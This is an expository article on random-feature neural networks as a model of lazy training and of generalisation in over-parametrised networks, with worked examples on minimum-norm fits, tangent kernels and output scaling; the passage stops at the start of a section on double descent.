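# Random neural networks as a model of lazy learning and of generalisation in over-parametrised networks

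## What is a network with random hidden weights, and what is it meant to explain?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a numerical strength, called a weight, and training normally adjusts all the weights until the outputs match a set of examples. In a random-feature model, training adjusts only the weights of the last layer, while those of the earlier, hidden layers keep their random starting values. Learning then becomes a problem in linear algebra, which theorists can analyse almost completely. They use the model as a simplified version of large trained networks, mostly to study why such networks predict well on new data when they have many more weights than training examples.

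### The memorisation puzzle

Older theories of learning suggest that such networks should predict badly. A model with enough adjustable parameters can fit any data, including noise, so a good fit is no evidence that it will predict new cases well.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image classifiers have this much freedom. They replaced every label in CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, no better than guessing. With the true labels and the same settings, the network also fitted every training image, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly. On ImageNet, which has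 over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95% of the random labels.

The network had the same capacity to memorise in both CIFAR10 runs, so capacity cannot explain why one run produced a good predictor and the other a useless one. Guarantees based on capacity therefore fail here. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity, is the ability of a class of models to fit random plus-or-minus labels. It is near its maximum for networks like these, which makes the resulting bound too loose to be useful. Explicit regularisation (devices that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights) also explains little of the good predictor's accuracy. The run that reached 85.75% used no weight penalty and no artificial enlargement of the training set, and adding both raised the accuracy only to 89%.

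Researchers had known of the gap between theory and practice since at least 1996, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) recounts, but the random-label experiment made it much harder to ignore. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the same puzzle arises in linear models. A linear model with more weights than examples can also fit any labels, and in that case we can write down exactly which fit training finds.

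### Freezing the hidden weights

The simplest network with a hidden layer has two layers of weights:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons has its own list of hidden weights $w_j$, forms the weighted sum $w_j\cdot x$, and passes it through a fixed non-linear function $\sigma$, the activation. A common choice is the ReLU, $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$. The network's output is a weighted sum of these results, with output weights $a_j$.

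Ordinary training adjusts both the $w_j$ and the $a_j$. In the random-feature model, we draw each $w_j$ once, typically from a normal distribution, and never change it. Each neuron is then a fixed function of the input, or feature, $\phi_j(x)=\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$, and $f$ is a weighted sum of these $m$ features. The network is still non-linear in $x$, but it is linear in the $a_j$, the only parameters still trained. Learning them is therefore linear regression, as *To Grok Grokking* (2026) observes of the same set-up. The frozen part can also be deep, and *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) treats networks with any number of random layers below a trained linear output.

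The frozen hidden layer cannot adapt to the task, so the model cannot learn features. *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* (2026) cites this limitation as its reason for going beyond random features. The model is an extreme case of lazy training, in which all the weights may change but the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation around the starting point.

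Given $n$ training examples $(x_i,y_i)$, let $\Phi$ be the $n \times m$ matrix whose row $i$ holds the feature values of example $i$. The predictions on the training set are then $\Phi a$, and the training error is the average squared difference between them and the labels $y$. The test error is the expected squared difference on new examples from the same source, and a model generalises when its test error is low.

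Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, $\Phi a=y$. It is possible for every choice of labels precisely when the rows of $\Phi$ are linearly independent, which requires at least as many neurons as examples. With random neurons, not many more are necessary. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, consider inputs whose directions all differ from one another, and from one another's opposites, by an angle of at least $\theta$. They prove that

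$$m\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\theta}\,\max\{n,\ \log(1/\delta)\}$$

neurons suffice with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $C$ is a universal constant. The result covers the ReLU and several other activations, and the dimension of the input does not enter. A wide enough random layer can thus memorise arbitrary labels with no training of its hidden weights at all, so it reproduces one half of the puzzle.

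Once $m$ exceeds $n$, an exact fit is never unique, and something has to choose among infinitely many. Ridge regression chooses by adding a penalty on large output weights. It minimises

$$\|\Phi a-y\|^2+\lambda\|a\|^2,$$

where $\|a\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\lambda>0$ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution in closed form:

$$a_\lambda=(\Phi^\top\Phi+\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

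If the rows of $\Phi$ are linearly independent, then as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero this tends to the minimum-norm solution $\hat a=\Phi^\top(\Phi\Phi^\top)^{-1}y$, which has the smallest sum of squared weights of all solutions that fit the data exactly.

Plain gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches the same solution without a penalty. It repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) give a short argument for this result in *Deep learning*. The gradient of the squared error is $2\Phi^\top(\Phi a-y)$, a combination of the rows of $\Phi$. If the weights start at zero, they are such a combination after every step, so they have the form $a=\Phi^\top\alpha$ for some list of $n$ numbers $\alpha$. An exact fit of that form must satisfy $\Phi\Phi^\top\alpha=y$, which has one solution, and that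 solution gives $\hat a$. Any other exact fit equals $\hat a+v$ for some nonzero $v$ with $\Phi v=0$. Then $v$ is perpendicular to $\hat a$, so by Pythagoras $\|\hat a+v\|^2=\|\hat a\|^2+\|v\|^2$, which is larger than $\|\hat a\|^2$. If the weights don't start at zero, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to where they started.

### An example by hand

Take inputs of the form $(t,1)$, where the constant 1 lets a neuron switch on at a point other than zero. Let the three frozen neurons have weights $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,2)$. Their features are $\max(t,0)$, $\max(t-1,0)$ and $\max(2-t,0)$. The two training points are $t=1$ with label 1 and $t=2$ with label 2, so

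$$\Phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\2&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The weights $(1,0,0)$ fit both points, since the first neuron alone gives $f(t)=t$. Adding any multiple $s$ of $(-1,2,1)$ leaves the predictions at both training points unchanged, so every exact fit has the form $(1-s,\,2s,\,s)$. The sum of the squared weights is $1-2s+6s^2$, which is smallest at $s=1/6$. At the new point $t=3$, the features are 3, 2 and 0, so the prediction is $3(1-s)+4s=3+s$.

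| Exact fit | Output weights | Sum of squares | Prediction at $t=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s=0$ | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | 1 | 3 |
| $s=1$ | $(0,\,2,\,1)$ | 5 | 4 |
| $s=1/6$ (minimum norm) | $(5/6,\,1/3,\,1/6)$ | 5/6 | $19/6\approx 3.17$ |

Since $s$ can be any number, so can the prediction. An exact fit with $s=-3$ predicts 0 at $t=3$, and one with $s=100$ predicts 103. Both match the two data points, so only the rule for choosing among exact fits can exclude them. Gradient descent from zero leads to the minimum-norm fit, even though nobody specified that rule. If training had started at $(0,2,1)$, the error would already have been zero, so the weights would never have moved and the prediction would have stayed at 4.

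The minimum-norm fit also bends slightly away from the straight line $f(t)=t$ that a person would probably draw, because spreading the weight over three neurons gives a slightly smaller norm than putting it all on one. A small norm means simplicity as measured by these particular features, which may not match anyone's idea of a simple function. A ridge penalty with $\lambda=1$ would multiply each of the minimum-norm weights by 6/7 and predict about 2.71, giving up the exact fit for smaller weights.

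### Kernels and inductive bias

The minimum-norm predictor has a second form, in which the neurons disappear from view. Substituting $\hat a=\Phi^\top\alpha$ into the network gives

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x,x_i),\qquad k(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi_j(x)\,\phi_j(x').$$

The function $k$ is a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are, here by how strongly the same neurons respond to both. A prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and the weights solve $K\alpha=y$, where $K=\Phi\Phi^\top$ is the table of similarities between training examples. In the worked example, $\alpha=(1/6,\,1/3)$. The new point has similarity 3 to the first training point and 8 to the second, which gives $3/6+8/3=19/6$ again. Two sets of features with the same kernel give the same predictions, so the kernel determines everything that a linear method of this kind can learn.

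The kernel is random because the neurons are. Divided by $m$, it is an average over independent draws, and as the network widens it approaches $\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x')]$, the random-feature kernel. For some activations this expectation has a simple formula. If each neuron outputs only the sign of $w\cdot x$, and the inputs have length one, the kernel is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(x\cdot x')$, which is 1 for identical inputs, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

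Methods like these can interpolate and still predict well. Zhang and colleagues solved $K\alpha=y$ exactly, with no penalty, on the MNIST handwritten digits and got a test error of 1.2%. On CIFAR10, a standard kernel on the raw pixels had an error of 46%. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with 32,000 random filters, the error fell to 17%. The trained Inception network, also without a weight penalty or enlarged training set, had an error of about 14%. So frozen random features can also memorise a training set of real images and still predict well, but the comparison does not show that they and trained networks succeed for the same reason.

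A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one function over another when both fit the training data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes a restriction, which rules out some functions, from a soft bias, which allows every function but favours some. One of its examples of a soft bias is a polynomial of very high order with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. The polynomial can fit pure noise, but it fits a straight line to points that lie on one. The minimum-norm rule is also a soft bias. In the three-neuron example, the network can fit both the labels $(1,2)$ and the equally large labels $(2,-1)$, but the smallest sum of squared weights that fits them is 5/6 for the first pair and 5 for the second.

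Wilson concludes that deep learning never required rethinking generalisation, but the dispute with Zhang and colleagues is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Wilson agrees that measures of raw capacity fail to explain the results, and argues that other long-standing theories, which weigh functions by how strongly a learner prefers them, can. The evidence includes a linear random-feature model that shows double descent, in which test error peaks when exact fitting first becomes possible and falls again as the model grows. But knowing that a network has such preferences, or a soft bias, is not enough to tell which functions it prefers or whether the preference suits the data. A small norm does not settle these questions by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the MNIST images with wavelets halved the test error while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.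 The norm ranks different fits on the same features, but it is a poor guide to whether the features are good.

### Where the model came from

The earliest neural networks already had random hidden units, in a bottom layer of randomly connected "associator units". According to *On the origins of randomization-based feedforward neural networks*, researchers in 1988 were choosing the centres of radial basis functions (neurons that respond to inputs near a given point) at random. In 1992 Schmidt and colleagues published a network with random hidden weights and a fitted output layer, and Pao and colleagues proposed the random vector functional-link network, which adds direct connections from input to output. The review *Random vector functional link network* (2022) credits Igelnik and Pao with proving in 1994 that such networks are universal approximators, meaning that they can approximate any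 reasonable function as closely as desired. The idea returned in the mid-2000s as the "extreme learning machine". Wang and Wan objected in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"* (2008) that it repeated earlier work and needed no new name.

The term "random features" comes from a different problem. Kernel methods were popular and accurate, but they required a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples, which grows with the square of the number of examples. *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) used random features whose products approximate a kernel chosen in advance. Its best-known features are cosines with random frequencies. With 500 of them, ridge regression on a census data set of 32,000 people took 9 seconds and misclassified 14.9% of test cases, compared with 7 minutes and 15.1% for an exact kernel method. But on a forest-cover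 data set, the cosines had 11.6% error, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. A second kind of random feature, based on random grids, matched the exact method on that data set in 25 minutes instead of 44 hours.

A year later the same two researchers dropped the target kernel. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* analyses networks whose hidden parameters are drawn from some distribution $p$ and whose output weights alone are fitted. Its main theorem shows that, with $n$ examples and $m$ random neurons, the expected loss comes within roughly $C(1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt m)$ of the best that any function in a certain class can achieve. Functions in that class give a neuron with parameters $w$ a weight of at most $C\,p(w)$. The guarantee doesn't cover functions that rely heavily on neurons unlikely to be drawn from $p$, so choosing $p$ means making an assumption about the function to be learned.

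### Two kinds of random network

All of this work trains the output weights, but a separate line of research trains nothing and draws every weight at random, so each draw gives a complete function. Some functions come up more often than others, and their probabilities form what Bayesian statisticians call a prior over functions. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that, for a large class of networks, this prior approaches a Gaussian process as the number of hidden neurons grows. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal, and a kernel specifies how strongly they vary together. Neal's argument did not supply the kernel, which Williams derived in closed form for certain activations and weight distributions in *Computing with infinite networks*.

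For a two-layer network with independent, zero-mean output weights, the covariance of the outputs is, up to scale, the same random-feature kernel that appears when the hidden weights are frozen and the output weights are trained. The two models are still used to study different questions. When only the hidden weights are random, the output weights are fitted to the data by regression, and the model is a limiting case of how wide networks train. When all the weights are random, the network can be fitted by guess-and-check, which means drawing whole networks until one fits the training examples and then testing how well it predicts. This involves no gradient descent, so any success must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

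## In what sense is freezing the hidden weights the extreme case of lazy training?

In a random-feature model the hidden weights stay at their initial values, and in lazy training they move only a little. For some choices of initial weights and scaling, a very wide network trained in full ends up as a random-feature model. For others, the small movements of the hidden weights together produce a sizeable share of what the network learns, and the network approaches a different linear model, whose features are also fixed but more numerous.

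### Replacing a network by its tangent

Put all the weights of a network, hidden and output, into one long list $\theta$, with starting value $\theta_0$. The linearised model is

$$\bar f(x;\theta)=f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. It relates to the network as a tangent line relates to a curve. The model is linear in $\theta$ but usually not in $x$, and the derivatives at $\theta_0$ are its features.

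Early in training, gradient descent on a network always follows nearly the same path as gradient descent on its linearised model. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training as the case in which the two paths stay close until training stops. A random-feature model meets this definition trivially at any width, because it is linear in its trained weights and so equals its own linearisation.

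A network that trains all its weights needs a further condition. Write $h(\theta)$ for its predictions and $y$ for the targets. The slope $\|Dh\|$ is the size of the first derivative of $h$ in the weights, and the curvature $\|D^2h\|$ is the size of the second. To reach the targets, the weights have to travel a distance of roughly $\|h(\theta_0)-y\|/\|Dh\|$. Over that distance the slope changes by about the curvature times the distance. Dividing by the slope gives its relative change, and lazy training requires this to be small:

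$$\kappa=\|h(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}\ \ll\ 1.$$

Chizat and colleagues derive the same criterion from a single gradient step. A step of size $\eta$ on the training error $F=\tfrac12\|h-y\|^2$ lowers the error by a fraction of about $\eta\|\nabla F\|^2/F$ and changes the slope by a fraction of at most about $\eta\|\nabla F\|\,\|D^2h\|/\|Dh\|$. When $\kappa$ is small, the error drops substantially before the slope has changed much. The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, since training can be lazy even when $\kappa$ is large.

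For example, suppose a model has one weight and output $h(\theta)=\theta^2-1$, and training starts at $\theta=1$, where the output is 0 and the slope and curvature are both 2. If the target is 3, gradient descent moves the weight to 2, which doubles the slope. The linearised model $2(\theta-1)$ reaches the target at 2.5, so it approximates the original poorly, as $\kappa=1.5$ would suggest. If the output is multiplied by 100, the weight barely moves to reach the same target: the model $100(\theta^2-1)$ gets there at $\theta\approx1.0149$, and its linearisation at 1.015. The slope changes by only 1.5%, and $\kappa=0.015$.

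Scaling also makes the fitting easier. With a target of −3, the original model gets stuck at −1, the lowest value it can produce. The scaled model reaches −3 at $\theta\approx0.985$.

### Scaling the output

The same thing happens in general. Multiplying the output of a model by $\alpha$ multiplies both its slope and its curvature by $\alpha$, so

$$\kappa_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\,\|\alpha h(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2h(\theta_0)\|}{\|Dh(\theta_0)\|^2}.$$

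If the initial output $\alpha h(\theta_0)$ stays bounded, $\kappa_\alpha$ falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. This does not depend on the model being a neural network or having many weights. Earlier work had found lazy behaviour in heavily over-parametrised networks, and Chizat and colleagues argue that a choice of scale, often an implicit one, caused it.

Their theorems make this precise for smooth models whose initial output is zero. If the loss is divided by $\alpha^2$ to keep the speed of training comparable as $\alpha$ grows, the weights move by order $1/\alpha$ over any fixed training time. The weights of the full and linearised models differ by order $1/\alpha^2$, and their predictions by order $1/\alpha$. The constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with the training time, but for the squared error, a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps also holds. If the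 model has enough independent directions of change at $\theta_0$ to fit any small change in the labels, the full and linearised models stay close for all time and the training error falls exponentially. Otherwise, lazy training still converges quickly, but possibly to a local minimum near $\theta_0$ that is worse than solutions farther away.

One simple way to make the initial output zero is to subtract the initial function from the network. Another is to create the neurons in pairs with identical hidden weights and opposite output weights, so that their outputs cancel until training begins.

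In a two-layer ReLU network, large initial weights have the same effect as a large $\alpha$. Multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^2$, so tripling the initial weights is equivalent to setting $\alpha=9$. Here too the initial output must stay bounded, for instance by pairing neurons.

The proof that the weights stay close to their starting values looks circular at first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sets it out in terms of the predictions on the $n$ training examples, $z=\alpha f$. Let $J$ be the matrix whose row $i$ is the gradient $\nabla f(x_i;\theta)$, and let $K=JJ^\top$. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

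$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\alpha^2K\,(z-y).$$

As long as the eigenvalues of $K$ stay between two positive numbers $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$, the error $\|z-y\|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha^2\sigma_{\min}t}$. Adding up the speed of the weights over the whole of training then gives

$$\|\theta(t)-\theta_0\|\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_{\max}}}{\alpha\,\sigma_{\min}}\,\|z(0)-y\|.$$

But $K$ depends on the weights, so the bound on their movement assumes that the eigenvalues of $K$ stay within a given range, and they stay there only if the weights have not moved far. We can resolve this circularity by considering the first time an eigenvalue would leave its range. The bound holds up to that time. If $\alpha$ is large, the bound keeps the weights too close to $\theta_0$ for any eigenvalue to have left its range, so no such time exists.

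### Why width can act like a scale

Take a two-layer network with a factor $s_m$ in front,

$$f(x)=s_m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

and draw the initial weights independently, with mean zero and a size that does not depend on $m$. The initial outputs of the neurons largely cancel, so their sum has size of order $s_m\sqrt m$. The squared slope adds up over the neurons and is of order $m\,s_m^2$. The curvature does not add up, because no second derivative mixes the weights of two different neurons, and it stays at order $s_m$. Putting these into the criterion, with targets of order one, Chizat and colleagues get

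$$\kappa\ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{m\,s_m}.$$

Training therefore becomes lazy with width whenever $m\,s_m$ grows without limit. The two standard choices of $s_m$ fall on opposite sides of this condition.

| Order of magnitude | $s_m=1/\sqrt m$ | $s_m=1/m$ |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | $1$ | $1/\sqrt m$ |
| Squared slope | $1$ | $1/m$ |
| Curvature | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1/m$ |
| Bound on $\kappa$ | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |
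| Movement of each weight needed to change the output by order one | $1/\sqrt m$ | $1$ |

The two columns describe the same network with its output scaled differently. Since $1/\sqrt m=\sqrt m\cdot(1/m)$, multiplying the output of a network with the $1/m$ factor by $\alpha=\sqrt m$ gives the network with the $1/\sqrt m$ factor. Widening the latter therefore raises $\alpha$.

With the factor $1/m$, the output is an average over neurons. If the learning rate grows with $m$ to make up for the smaller gradients, each neuron moves by an amount that does not shrink with width. In the infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, the hidden neurons still learn features, and a partial differential equation describes how the distribution of weights across neurons changes. According to *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026), the functions that two-layer networks represent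 in this regime lie in the Barron space. This space contains suitably bounded combinations of neurons drawn from any distribution, whereas a random-feature model is limited to neurons drawn from its initial distribution.

Infinite width alone therefore does not make a network lazy. According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, whether it becomes lazy depends on how the initial scale of the weights, the learning rate and the width relate to one another. For deeper networks, researchers developed a scaling called maximal update parametrisation, or μP, to preserve feature learning as width grows (*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, 2026). By contrast, under the usual initialisation, in which the variance of a weight is inversely proportional to the width of the previous layer, Chizat and colleagues expect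 lazy behaviour once all the layers are wide enough. They add, based on experiments with image classifiers, that the networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit.

### Small movements that add up

A numerical example explains the last row of the table. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, so that the factor $1/\sqrt m$ is $1/100$, and every other quantity is about 1. If the hidden weights of each neuron move by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the network's output at a given input, each neuron adds about $0.01/100=0.0001$ to the output, and the 10,000 neurons together add about 1. The output has then changed by as much as the labels typically vary, even though every hidden weight has "barely moved".

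The direction in which each neuron moves matters as much as the distance. If each neuron moved by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel and the output would change by only about $\sqrt{10{,}000}\times0.0001=0.01$. Gradient descent avoids this cancellation because it moves each weight according to that weight's own effect on the error.

The same calculation explains why the linear approximation stays accurate. Its error in each neuron is proportional to the square of the movement, so it is about $0.01^2/100=10^{-6}$. Over all the neurons, the errors add up to about 0.01, which is small compared with the change of 1 in the output. With the factor $1/m$, each neuron would have to move by about 1 to produce the same change, and the squared terms would be as large as the linear ones.

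Training changes the network's output by order one but barely changes the representation inside it. Each hidden neuron responds to a given input almost as it did before training, and averages over the neurons, such as the similarity between two inputs' hidden representations, change by about 1%. This is what theorists mean when they describe the features of such networks as "stuck" at initialisation, as *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks* does. Not everyone agrees that a "feature" has to be the output of a hidden neuron. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) proposes another definition, under which features do evolve in infinitely wide lazy networks, but accepts that with one hidden layer the neurons' own outputs stay random and fixed.

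### The two parts of the tangent kernel

The linearised model is a linear method on fixed features, so a kernel determines what it can learn. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced this kernel in 2018 as the neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at another. If the network's prediction at $x'$ is too high by $e$, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on that example changes the prediction at $x$ by about $-\eta\,K(x,x')\,e$.

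For the two-layer network with the factor $1/\sqrt m$, the derivative with respect to the output weight $a_j$ is $\sigma(w_j\cdot x)/\sqrt m$. With respect to the hidden weights $w_j$ it is $a_j\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,x/\sqrt m$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the activation. Multiplying the derivatives at $x$ by those at $x'$ and summing gives

$$K(x,x')=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{j}\sigma(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x')}_{\text{output part}}+\underbrace{\frac{x\cdot x'}{m}\sum_{j}a_j^2\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_j\cdot x')}_{\text{hidden part}}.$$

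Freezing the hidden weights removes the hidden part of the tangent kernel and leaves the output part, which is the kernel of the random-feature model. As the network gets wider, the output part approaches its infinite-width limit, the random-feature kernel.

The linearised model thus has many more features than the frozen one. Each neuron supplies one feature through its output weight and $d$ more through its hidden weights. For images of 784 pixels, 1,000 neurons give the frozen model 1,000 features and the linearised model 785,000. All of these features depend on the random initial weights, so Chizat and colleagues describe the linearised two-layer network as also being a kind of random-feature model. Zhao likewise notes that the tangent kernel is richer than the frozen one but still belongs to a theory of fixed features.

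For ReLU neurons both parts have simple formulas, which Chizat and colleagues give for general inputs. Suppose that the inputs have length one and lie at an angle $\varphi$ to each other, that the hidden weights are standard normal, and that the output weights have mean square 1. As the width grows, the two parts approach

$$K_{\text{out}}=\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi}{2\pi},\qquad K_{\text{hid}}=\frac{(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi}{2\pi}.$$

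| Angle between inputs | Output part | Hidden part | Tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 60° | 0.304 | 0.167 | 0.471 |
| 90° | 0.159 | 0 | 0.159 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden part is the cosine of the angle times the probability that a random neuron is switched on for both inputs. At 60° that probability is one third, and the cosine halves it to one sixth. At 90° a quarter of the neurons respond to both inputs, but the two inputs move their hidden weights in perpendicular directions, so a step for one input has no effect on the other. At 180° no neuron responds to both inputs.

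At an angle of 0°, the hidden part makes up half of the kernel, so deleting it is a large change. Besides slowing learning, the deletion makes the frozen model generalise less locally than the linearised one. Suppose one training step raises the prediction at some input by 1. At an input 60° away, the same step raises the prediction by $0.304/0.500\approx0.61$ in the frozen model but by 0.47 in the linearised one. At 90°, the increases are 0.32 and 0.16.

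Beyond 90° the two models can change the prediction in opposite directions. At 120° the output part is about 0.054 and the hidden part about −0.083. Their sum is negative, so when both layers are trained, raising the prediction at one input lowers it at the other. This cannot happen in a frozen ReLU network, because its features are never negative and so neither is their kernel.

In deeper networks, each layer of weights contributes a term to the tangent kernel. Freezing all the weights except those in the last layer leaves only that layer's term.

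### When the hidden part disappears

The hidden part contains the factor $a_j^2$, so its size depends on the initial output weights. If these weights start at ±0.1 instead of ±1, the hidden part shrinks to a hundredth. A step that raises the prediction by 1 at one input then raises it by 0.606 at an input 60° away, compared with 0.609 in the frozen model.

If the output weights start at exactly zero, the hidden weights receive no gradient on the first step. Under the $1/\sqrt m$ scaling, the output weights then grow to order $1/\sqrt m$, which is enough to fit the labels. The gradient for the hidden weights contains both $a_j$ and the factor $1/\sqrt m$, so those weights move only by order $1/m$. As in the earlier count, the movement of each neuron's hidden weights changes the output by about $(1/\sqrt m)(1/\sqrt m)(1/m)$, and the sum over $m$ neurons is of order $1/m$. This contribution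 now vanishes as the network widens, so training all the weights gives nearly the same function as training the output weights alone.

E, Ma and Wu (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Optimization and Generalization Properties of Two-layer Neural Network*, prove a result of this kind for ReLU networks. Their network has no factor in front of the sum. The hidden weights start as random vectors of length one, and each output weight starts at $+\beta$ or $-\beta$. The comparison is with a random-feature model that has the same initial weights but trains only the output layer. For $\beta\le1$ and a sufficiently wide network, with high probability the two predictions differ at every moment of training by at most

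$$\frac{C}{\lambda}\left(\frac1{\sqrt m}+\beta+\sqrt m\,\beta^3\right).$$

Here $C$ depends only on the allowed probability of failure, and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the random-feature kernel on the training inputs, divided by $n$. The bound tends to zero as the width grows if $\beta$ shrinks faster than $m^{-1/6}$. The last term arises because the hidden part of the kernel is proportional to $\beta^2$ and the initial output, which training has to correct, can be as large as $\sqrt m\,\beta$.

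With $\beta=1/\sqrt m$ the bound is of order $1/\sqrt m$. At the start, this network computes the same function as one with a factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front and output weights of ±1, for which the hidden part does not vanish. The two train differently because the size of a gradient depends on how we write the weights. The output responds about equally to a change in an output weight or a hidden weight when the factor is in front, but about $\sqrt m$ times more strongly to a change in an output weight when the factor is absorbed into the output weights. Nearly all the learning then happens in the output weights. In this second case, E and colleagues bound the movement of each output weight by order $1/m$ and the movement of each neuron's hidden weights by order $m^{-3/2}$.

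The balance between the layers therefore matters. Combining small output weights with hidden weights of ordinary size brings the network closer to the random-feature model. Making the weights of both layers small at fixed width instead lowers the scale of the whole model, which takes it out of the lazy regime and lets the hidden neurons move.

The theorem gives a clear limit but is of little use for networks of practical size. It requires a width of at least order $n^2/\lambda^4$, and $\lambda$ is never more than $1/n$, so the width must be at least of order $n^6$. For 1,000 training examples, that is $10^{18}$ neurons, ignoring constants. The counting argument suggests that the agreement begins at much smaller widths, but the proof does not establish this.

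*SGD Learns the Conjugate Kernel Class of the Network* (Daniely, 2017) gives a weaker guarantee for deeper networks. It covers stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, when all the weights are trained and the output layer starts at zero. If the network is large enough and the steps are small enough, its expected loss at some step comes within a chosen margin of the best that any function of bounded norm in the random-feature kernel's space can achieve. For depths up to the logarithm of the input dimension, the required network size grows only polynomially with the norm bound and the inverse of the margin.

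The proof first shows that, with the hidden layers fixed at their random initial values, some small set of output weights gives nearly the best loss. By a standard argument for linear models, training only the output layer would find weights that do about as well. When all the layers train, the hidden layers change slowly enough that the same output weights remain good throughout, so the argument still applies.

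Daniely therefore proves that full training does at least about as well as the kernel, but leaves open whether it does better. E and colleagues show that in their regime the fully trained network computes almost the same function as the frozen model, so it cannot learn anything there that the frozen model cannot. Daniely's guarantee also covers only a small part of what a network can represent. For a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ inputs and $m$ hidden neurons, learning the functions it covers takes on the order of $m^{1/3}$ examples, compared with $m^2$ for all the functions the network can compute.

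### What remains of the initial function

Lazy and frozen models can also differ in what they do with the function that the network computes before training. With an initial function $f_0$ and the squared error, lazy training to an exact fit ends close to

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

where the $\alpha_i$ make the sum equal to $y_i-f_0(x_i)$ at each training point. Training corrects $f_0$ exactly at those points, but elsewhere some of it can survive as random noise in the predictions. A frozen model whose output weights start at zero has no such term, and pairing the neurons removes it from a lazy network.

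*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) analyses the random-feature and tangent models both with and without the initial function $f_0$. With quadratic target functions and unlimited data, a badly scaled $f_0$ makes the lazy model more sensitive to small changes in the input. The conclusions of a theorem about "the lazy limit" may therefore depend on whether $f_0$ is included, as well as on which part of the kernel remains.

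| Object | What moves | What is learned |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network (random-feature model) | Only the output weights | A weighted sum of the random neurons, which the random-feature kernel determines |
| Linearised model | All the weights, but the derivatives keep their initial values | A correction to the initial function, which the full tangent kernel determines |
| Network trained lazily | All the weights; with the factor $1/\sqrt m$ and output weights of order one, each moves by order $1/\sqrt m$ | Nearly the same function as the linearised model; nearly the same as the frozen one if the hidden part of the kernel is negligible |
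| Network trained with feature learning | All the weights; in the mean-field limit, the hidden weights move by order one | The features themselves as well as the weights on them, so the kernel changes in response to the data |

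## Why does adding more random neurons not ruin generalisation?

As we add neurons to a random-feature model trained without a ridge penalty, its test error typically falls, rises to a sharp peak when there are as many neurons as training examples, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Classical statistics explains the rise but not the second fall, during which the model fits every noisy label exactly. Both the peak and the second fall depend on how large the output weights must be to fit the data.

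### The peak

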